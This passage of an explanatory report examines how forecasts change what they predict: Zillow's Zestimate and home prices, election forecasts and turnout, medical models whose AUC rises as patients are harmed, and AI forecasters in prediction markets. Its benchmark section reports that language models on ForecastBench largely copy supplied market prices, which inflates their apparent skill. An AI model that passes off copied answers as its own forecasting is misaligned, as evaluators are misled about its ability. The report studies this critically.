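| Midrange | 12% | 12% | 8.5% | 3.5 points |
| Rich | 10% | 7% | 5.7% | 4.3 points |

In the example, the least accurate estimate helps the most. The example also suggests why midrange neighborhoods might gain least. People there may already have a fair idea of home values, and the estimates are less accurate there than in rich neighborhoods.

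The researchers conclude that the Zestimate reduces inequality. This is true in percentage terms, but the dollar gap between poor and rich neighborhoods could still widen. If buyer surplus were $10,000 in a poor neighborhood and $40,000 in a rich one, a 9.09 percent gain in the poor neighborhood would be worth about $900, and a 7.26 percent gain in the rich one about $2,900.

INFORMS also quotes one of the researchers as saying that total surplus could rise by "another 31%" if estimates in poor neighborhoods were as accurate as those in rich ones. This probably means 31 percent of the Zestimate's benefit, because introducing the Zestimate added less than 10 percent to total surplus and making it more accurate is unlikely to add more than that.

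### Errors that everyone shares

Malik and Manzoor use a painting worth $100 to explain how an estimate could do harm. Without an algorithm, people's valuations differ from $100 by up to about $20. As people learn from one another, their errors mostly cancel, and the painting's sale price is within about $4 of its true worth.

Now suppose an algorithm prices the painting at $110 and everyone gives that price half the weight. Their valuations center on $105, and the painting sells within about $2 of that. People still resolve most of their disagreements, but they can't correct the $5 error because they all share it. If we treat the ranges as standard deviations, this algorithm makes the sale price less accurate whenever its error is more than about $7.

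The same reasoning applies to homes. In the simple version of the model, only a sixth of the variance in private valuations remains in sale prices, but bargaining removes none of the estimate's error. The typical squared error of a sale price is therefore

(1/6) × (1 − a)² × variance of private errors + a² × variance of the estimate's true errors

where a is the pass-through. If people and the estimate are both typically off by 10 percent, the results are:

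| Pass-through | Error in individual valuations | Error in sale prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.15 | 8.6% | 3.8% |
| 0.3 | 7.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A person gets the most accurate valuation by giving the estimate half the weight. But if everyone does this, sale prices become less accurate than they would be without the estimate, because the market would have removed most of the private errors anyway. Prices are most accurate at a pass-through of about 0.14, almost exactly what Malik and Manzoor measured.

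That match is partly luck, because it depends on the estimate and private valuations being equally accurate. If the estimate were typically off by 20 percent and private valuations by 10 percent, a pass-through of 0.15 would raise the error in sale prices from 4.1 to 4.6 percent.

The risk is greater for cheap homes, where pass-through may be as high as 0.5. At that level, the error in the table is 5.4 percent, compared with 4.1 percent without an estimate. Many of these homes are probably in the poor neighborhoods that gain most in the other model.

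*Information Provision in the Housing Market*, a short research proposal by Xiao, suggests testing the Zestimate's effect by measuring price dispersion, the spread of prices around what is normal for such homes. Xiao expects good estimates to reduce the spread and bad ones to increase it. But low dispersion isn't always a good sign, because a shared mistake could make a hundred similar houses all sell for 10 percent too much, with very little spread in their prices.

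### When sellers lose

Sellers can earn more on average even when prices become less accurate. In Malik and Manzoor's model, disagreement about a home's value costs the seller money because she has to spend time finding out what buyers will pay. Relying more on the estimate reduces this cost, and the estimate's errors raise the price about as often as they lower it. A risk-neutral seller, who cares only about her average earnings, therefore gains from relying on the estimate, even if she relies on it completely.

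A risk-averse seller also cares how much her proceeds might vary. Suppose that without an estimate she would spend $6,000 finding the right price, and her proceeds would have a standard deviation of $8,000. If she relied entirely on Zillow's estimate, she would spend nothing, but the standard deviation would be $30,000. If she would pay 25 cents to remove each dollar of standard deviation, her combined cost of search and risk would be $8,000 without the estimate and $7,500 with it. At 50 cents, it would be $10,000 without the estimate and $15,000 with it, so she would be better off if Zillow had never published one.

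Malik and Manzoor's formula, like this example, penalizes the standard deviation, although the utility function they name normally penalizes the variance. A seller can still lose if the variance is used instead, but how risk-averse she must be to lose changes. The sign error in their derivation has almost no effect here.

Complete reliance on an estimate is both unavoidable and harmful only when the estimate's true error falls within a middle range. A very accurate estimate exposes sellers to little risk. If an estimate's typical error is more than about twice people's own, complete reliance is no longer the only possible outcome. Malik and Manzoor prove that a harmful range can exist, but they don't show that real sellers face estimates in that range.

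In the model, the sellers with the most to gain are impatient, risk-neutral and already good at pricing homes. This fits a company that resells hundreds of homes better than a family selling one. The company's lucky and unlucky sales will roughly cancel out, while the family may have most of its savings in a single house.

### Whether people know how reliable the estimate is

The estimates are right on average in both models. In the *Marketing Science* model, their accuracy is fixed, and influence does not make them look more reliable than they are. In Malik and Manzoor's model, the estimate's influence shrinks its measured error, so people trust the estimate too much.

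For example, an owner whose own valuations are typically off by 12 percent might give about three quarters of the weight to an estimate with a reported error of 7 percent. If 7 percent is also the true error, her combined valuation will typically be off by 6.0 percent. If the true error is 8.2 percent, as it would be with a pass-through of 0.15, she will be off by 6.8 percent. In that case she trusts the estimate slightly too much, but her valuation is still much more accurate than it would have been without it.

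A homeowner would do better to ignore the Zestimate only if its true error were more than about 15.6 percent. For an error that large to be measured as 7 percent, at least 55 percent of it would have to carry over into the sale price (a pass-through of 0.55). The best estimate of pass-through for the whole market is far lower, so the Zestimate probably helps the average owner value her home. This conclusion is less certain for the cheapest homes.

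### A number both sides can see

The Zestimate can also help a buyer and seller agree, as Yu suggests, because both can see it. This benefit depends much less on accuracy than the others do.

Suppose a seller will accept $420,000 or more and a buyer will pay up to $450,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, but neither knows the other's limit, and the deal may collapse while they haggle. A published estimate of $435,000 gives them an obvious place to settle. An estimate of $425,000 or $445,000 could save the deal just as well, although it would shift $10,000 from one side to the other compared with $435,000. An estimate of $480,000 might ruin the deal by convincing the seller that the buyer's best offer is far too low.

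AI assistants for real estate agents may also make searching and bargaining quicker and easier. *AI Copilots in Real Estate* found that buyers in China spent less time searching and gave better ratings after the sale, even though prices rose. Both sides benefited, which suggests that the software did more than transfer money from buyers to sellers.

### Racial gaps in prices

Yu also suggests that reliance on the Zestimate might reduce racial disparities in home prices by giving people less biased information. This could happen when buyers pay less for a home because of its owner's race. Suppose two identical houses on the same street would otherwise sell for $400,000 and $380,000 because of this bias, and both have an estimate of $390,000. With a pass-through of 0.15, they would sell for $398,500 and $381,500, and the gap would shrink from $20,000 to $17,000.

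The estimate would not help if buyers undervalued every home in the neighborhood, because the model learns from those sales. Tech Policy Press' *AI in Property Valuation* makes this point about valuation software in general. Even a model that predicted every sale price perfectly would reproduce the discrimination already in those prices, and owners in the neighborhood would still get too little for their homes.

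There is stronger evidence that algorithms can reduce racial gaps when investors use them to decide what to buy. Raymond (2025), in *The Market Effects of Algorithms*, studied counties in Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee that digitized their property records at different times. Digital records made it cheaper to value homes by algorithm, and investors who used algorithms entered the market.

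Minority-owned homes sold for 5.8 percent less than similar white-owned homes in the same small area before the switch, and 3.2 percent less afterward. Average prices rose by 5 percent for minority-owned homes and 2 percent for white-owned homes. Raymond found no evidence that the investors overpaid, since they earned similar margins on homes bought from minority and white owners.

These investors made only about 2 percent of all purchases, so they could not have closed so much of the gap alone. Most of the reduction came from people buying homes to live in, who paid more for minority-owned homes than before. The effect occurred mainly among homes with digital records and barely spread to others nearby. Raymond therefore attributes it mostly to competition from the investors, and much less to higher prices for comparable homes.

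This supports the idea that an algorithm can correct human bias, but it is only indirect evidence about the Zestimate, because the investors made actual bids and Zillow only publishes an estimate. In counties where digital records did not attract such investors, the racial gap did not change significantly. Better data may do little for an owner unless someone uses it to make her a higher offer.

Who uses an algorithm can matter as much as how well it works. A 2021 study by Shunyuan Zhang and colleagues, summarized on a Carnegie Mellon University faculty page, examined Airbnb's optional pricing software for hosts. White hosts had earned $12.16 more a day than comparable Black hosts. Among hosts who adopted the software, this gap shrank by 71.3 percent. But Black hosts were much less likely to adopt it, so the gap across all hosts grew. Zillow avoids this adoption problem by showing its estimates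 to everyone, but some people may still trust or use them more than others.

### What a benefit measure can't replace

A measure of an estimate's benefit, unlike its error rate, depends on what people would have known without the estimate. An estimate with a 15 percent error in one neighborhood can therefore be more valuable than an estimate with a 7 percent error in another. The benefit measure can also include shorter searches, better matches and deals that would otherwise have collapsed.

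But researchers need to know the estimate's true error to calculate the benefit. The owner in the earlier example, whose own valuations are off by 12 percent, sees a reported error of 7 percent. If pass-through were 0.7, the true error could be as high as 23 percent. At that level, researchers who used the reported figure would conclude that the estimate had reduced her error to 6 percent, when her error had risen to about 17 percent.

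Zillow could test part of the benefit by hiding estimates at random. If published estimates make sellers more patient, homes with visible estimates should sell for more on average than homes with hidden ones. If sale prices typically vary by 10 percent around the stored estimates, about 1,600 sales in each group would be enough to detect a 1 percent difference. However, a difference could also arise because sellers follow high estimates more closely than low ones. The buyers' gain is harder to test because sales records show what buyers paid but not the most they would have paid.

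## Election, medical and market forecasts by AI and statistical models

People who read a home-value estimate help set the price it predicts, and they tend to pull that price toward the estimate. But an election forecast that gives a candidate a high chance of winning can make people less willing to vote, which may hurt that candidate. A medical model can look more accurate because doctors who follow it withhold a treatment that works. AI models often copy prediction-market prices, but there is little evidence so far on how much they move those prices.

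### Elections

An election forecast can give a candidate's expected share of the vote or the chance of winning. The chance of winning usually looks more decisive. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) compared the two in a fictional Senate race, where 55 percent of the vote corresponded to an 87 percent chance of winning.

The 4,151 participants, all members of a survey panel, read about a candidate who shared their views. Those who saw a 55 percent chance of winning expected the candidate to get 56.5 percent of the vote on average. Those who saw an 87 percent chance expected 64.6 percent, which would be a landslide. People who saw a chance of winning were also about 7 points more certain, on a 100-point scale, of who would win. Some of them confused the two measures, since about 9 percent gave a vote share almost identical to the chance of winning they had just seen.

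A second experiment tested whether this certainty affects behavior. Each of 1,171 people started with $15 and played five rounds of a voting game. They joined a team, saw a forecast of its vote share and its chance of winning, and decided whether to pay $1 to vote. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. The researchers chose the forecasts at random, so any link between the forecasts and voting had to come from the players' reactions to them.

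Westwood and colleagues found that, compared with a 50 percent chance of winning, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the chance was 70 percent and by 6.9 points when it was 90 percent. They found no clear effect of the vote share, but the vote shares only ran from 40 to 60 percent. The estimated effect of one point of vote share was similar to that of one point of probability, though much less certain. Probabilities may matter more in practice mainly because a small lead in votes corresponds to a large lead in probability.

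A forecast that lowers turnout can make the favorite lose only if it keeps home a larger share of the favorite's supporters than of the opponent's. Suppose 510 of 1,000 likely voters prefer candidate A and 490 prefer B. If a confident forecast for A keeps 7 percent of each group home, A still wins by 474 votes to 456. If it keeps home 7 percent of A's supporters and none of B's, A loses by 474 to 490. If all of B's supporters vote, about 4 percent of A's would have to stay home for A to lose.

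The evidence for such a difference is mixed. In the voting game, players reacted about equally whether their team was ahead or behind. But in the survey, seeing a win probability raised people's certainty much more when their candidate was ahead. Forecasts may also reach one side more than the other. In 2016, the websites that published win probabilities had mostly left-leaning audiences, and most of them made Hillary Clinton the clear favorite.

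Even a small effect could have mattered in that election. Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 percent of the vote and Wisconsin by 0.8 percent. About 0.4 percent more votes from her supporters would have closed the gap in Michigan, and about 1.7 percent more in Wisconsin. But Westwood and colleagues measured votes in a game and could not observe what her supporters would have done without the forecasts, so their results do not show that forecasts made her lose either state.

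Unlike players in the game, many people vote out of duty, which would weaken the effect, but voting can also take hours, which could strengthen it. Westwood and colleagues cite a natural experiment in French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. This is much better evidence about real voters, but exit polls leave less doubt about the result than forecasts do. In American surveys, people who expected one candidate to win easily were about 2.5 percent less likely to vote than those who expected a close race. Some of those who expected an easy win may have cared less about politics.

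A forecast could also help the favorite. *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* cites a 1994 study by Ansolabehere and Iyengar in which television coverage of polls drew voters toward the leading candidate. If this effect outweighed the loss of turnout, the forecast would be self-fulfilling. An experiment that measures only turnout can't show which effect is larger.

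Some readers of a forecast also have much more influence than a single voter. James Comey, then FBI director, told Congress shortly before the 2016 election that he was reopening an investigation into Clinton's emails. Comey later said he had been certain she would win. Published forecasts were only one possible source of that certainty, but they could have affected the election through Comey even if no voter had read them.

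### Medicine

Doctors can change a medical outcome directly by giving or withholding treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model can harm patients by influencing these decisions, even as its performance appears to improve.

In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. The treatment has unpleasant side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients likely to live at least six months. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumor grows. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the model gives them a worse prognosis and they no longer receive radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumors respond best to it.

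The table uses invented numbers, with 100 patients in each group:

| Policy | Survivors with slow tumors | Survivors with fast tumors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow tumors | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

AUC is a common measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

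With only two groups, AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow tumors and the share of deceased patients who had fast ones, according to a formula in the paper's 2023 preprint. Under the old policy, both shares are 60 out of 100, so AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, they are 60 out of 80 and 80 out of 120, so AUC rises to 0.71. The model separates survivors from deceased patients better because 20 more patients with fast tumors have died.

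A model can also score worse because it helps patients. Suppose that 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment. If doctors use the model to give high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk, each group will have 20 heart attacks. The AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.50, so the model appears no better than chance even though using it prevented 20 heart attacks.

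A hospital therefore needs to know whom it treated under its old policy to interpret a change in AUC. In the radiotherapy example, patients with slow-growing tumors get the same treatment under both policies, so a higher AUC must mean that the other patients are doing worse. If the hospital had originally treated nobody, a higher AUC would mean that radiotherapy was helping the patients who now received it.

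AUC measures only ranking, so a hospital should also check calibration. The original model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast tumors would survive, but only 20 percent did under the new policy. The gap shows that something has changed, but the hospital might conclude that the model was too optimistic and retrain it to predict 20 percent. The new prediction would be a fixed point with zero measured error, because doctors would keep withholding the treatment that would have let 40 percent survive.

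Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed outcomes for either group of patients, for better or worse. Either the doctors treated everyone as before, or their changes to treatment had no effect on outcomes.

These results come from proofs and simulations, with no patient data. In some simulations, harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC, even with ordinary treatment effects. But the proofs assume two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. The definition of harm is also narrow, because some patients in the radiotherapy example might reasonably prefer a slightly shorter life without the side effects.

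Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how retraining could make such harm last. In their hypothetical case, a model predicts a 9 percent chance of survival for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance, so these patients die without it. The retrained model then predicts a 0 percent chance. If ECMO later improves, the model can't learn that these patients would benefit, because none of them receive it.

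*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and using cases in which doctors treated patients despite a poor prognosis. This would help if enough doctors had overruled the model. In the ECMO case there would be no such patients to learn from, and elsewhere doctors might overrule the model mainly for patients who looked unusually strong. A more reliable test would be to give the model to randomly chosen doctors or hospitals and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients treated without it.

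### Prediction markets and language models

Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 55 cents implies a chance of roughly 55 percent. An AI forecast could change other people's predictions, the market price, or the event itself, and evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others.

AI forecasts are now good enough to deserve attention. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI had probably caught up with people who have exceptional forecasting records (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

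*Programming Prescience* (2026) cites a study, *AI-Augmented Predictions*, which found that language-model assistants improve the accuracy of human forecasts, which implies that some people change their forecasts after consulting AI. But an assistant that helps one person is different from a published forecast that thousands of people see, and more accurate human forecasts don't necessarily change any event.

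There is some evidence that published forecasts can move market prices. On election night in 2018, a flaw in the live forecast by FiveThirtyEight, a political statistics site, briefly raised the Republicans' chance of winning the House to 60 percent. Westwood and colleagues note that the odds of a Republican win on PredictIt, a betting market, rose above 50 percent, and yields on US government bonds rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. The timing suggests that traders reacted to the forecast. But the forecast's error came from partial vote counts, which traders could also have misread on their own.

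Traders don't always follow a prominent forecast. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) describes how Nate Silver's model drifted toward Donald Trump for two weeks in 2024 and then drifted back. The model included an adjustment for the temporary boost Kamala Harris was expected to get after her party's convention, so when she didn't get one, Trump's chances in the forecast rose. No market price followed the drift. Silver had explained the adjustment publicly, so traders could decide whether it made sense.

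AI models can also move prices by trading. In September 2026, the investing app Public began letting its users deploy AI agents to trade Kalshi contracts, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*. Earlier that year, *Prediction Arena* (2026) tested language models with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. Its results show whether the models made or lost money, but give little evidence of how far their trades moved prices.

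*ForesightFlow* (2026) raises the question of how machine forecasters interact with market prices, but published measurements of their effect on prices are hard to find. The effect is difficult to measure partly because orders and prices can respond to the same news. If an AI agent buys a contract just after a favorable news report, the price might have risen without the purchase. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) relates price changes on Polymarket to the size of a trader's orders, but describes the comparison as observational.

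If AI models did move market prices, the prices wouldn't necessarily become more accurate. *ForecastGym* (2026) combined the average forecast of four models with the market price. The market alone had a Brier score of 0.176, where lower is better. A mix with 20 percent weight on the models scored 0.179. If the models had moved the price one fifth of the way toward their average forecast, it would have equaled this mix and been slightly less accurate. Better models could improve the price, and *ForecastGym* cites earlier work in which a mix of a model and the crowd was more accurate than either alone.

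### Benchmarks that include the market price

The evidence that language models copy market prices is much clearer. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, includes questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In its main competition, forecasters see the price or crowd forecast from about ten days before their answers are due. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market's number on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts typically differed from the market's by half a percentage point.

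A fair test compares a forecaster with one who simply copies the market. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), makes this comparison for 527 ForecastBench entrants. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after allowing for the number of comparisons.

Dominus also calculated that ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, on an index where higher is better. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The human experts had the price too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A forecast may also be close to the price because the forecaster reasoned independently from the same news, so similarity alone doesn't prove copying.

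*Do Your Own Research* (2026) withholds the market price from its models, on the grounds that a test that includes the price "measures price-copying, not forecasting". Hiding the price takes care because a model with web access can look it up or read about it in the news.

ForecastBench also uses market prices to score the questions it takes from markets. It subtracts the squared error of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's squared error. If AI trading has moved that price, the score changes even if the forecast and the outcome stay the same.

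Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance, an AI model correctly forecasts 70 percent, and the market price is 60 cents. The model's expected squared error is 0.21 and the market's is 0.22, an advantage of 0.01 for the model. If the model's trades raise the price to 65 cents, the market's expected error falls to 0.2125, and the model loses three quarters of its advantage. A good AI forecaster therefore looks less impressive when it moves the market price toward its own forecast, whereas Zillow's influence makes its error rate look better.

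A prediction-market price is a forecast, whereas a house price is the outcome Zillow predicts. An AI agent that raises the price of a hurricane contract from 40 to 60 cents doesn't affect the storm, but some events are easier to influence. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studies markets on what people will say, and a speaker who sees the price could decide to say the word. Voters may also read an election market's price as a chance of winning, so AI trading could in principle affect turnout. For that to happen, the trades would have to move the price, voters would have to notice, and one side would have to react more than the other. None of the studies above tested all these steps together.

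### What makes a forecast influential

Four features help explain why influence differs so much between these cases:

| Forecast | How many people see it | Can they affect the outcome? | Do they have independent information? | Does the outcome return as training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home value | Millions | Yes, they agree on the price | Some, from tours, agents and recent sales | Yes, from several million sales a year |
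| Election | Millions | Slightly as individuals, strongly as a group | Some, mostly from polls and news | Yes, but very slowly |
| Medical risk | A few doctors for each patient | Yes, through treatment | Yes, but a strict rule may override it | Yes, if the hospital retrains the model |
| AI forecast of a market event | From one trader to many readers | They can move the price, but usually not the event | Yes, from news and other traders | Yes, but trading usually hasn't affected it |

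For home values, influence is limited mainly because sellers and buyers have independent information, which would help explain why total pass-through is only about 0.15.

Whether a forecast reaches the people who control the outcome matters more than how many people see it. A single doctor can make a prediction of death come true. A hurricane forecast doesn't affect the storm, even if a million people read it. Information independent of the forecast helps only if people are allowed to act on it. For example, a doctor who thinks a patient would benefit from ECMO can't provide it if the hospital's rule forbids the treatment.

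Whether a model is retrained on outcomes mostly affects how long its mistakes last. A bad home-value estimate can affect neighboring estimates within weeks. Presidential elections happen only every four years. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who argue that there are too few presidential elections to evaluate forecasts properly. A forecaster would also need many elections to learn from the results how forecasts affect turnout.

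The direction of the influence depends on what people do with the prediction, not on any of the four features. Doctors who see a high risk of septic shock try to prevent it, which makes the forecast self-defeating. If they see a low chance of survival and give up on treatment, the forecast is self-fulfilling. The same hospital could have both kinds of model.

The housing figure of 0.15 therefore can't be applied to other forecasts, and for some forecasts no single number would be meaningful. Under the ECMO rule, for example, raising a patient's predicted survival from 9 to 11 percent could decide whether she gets the machine, while raising it from 30 to 32 percent wouldn't affect that decision.

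Among other AI forecasts, the closest match to the Zestimate would be a widely read forecast of a price at which its readers can trade. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a report that oil will rise by $20 within a week, which could prompt people to buy immediately and push the price up. Professional oil traders probably have better independent information than most home sellers. They can also profit by betting against a bad forecast, whereas betting against an overpriced house is much harder.
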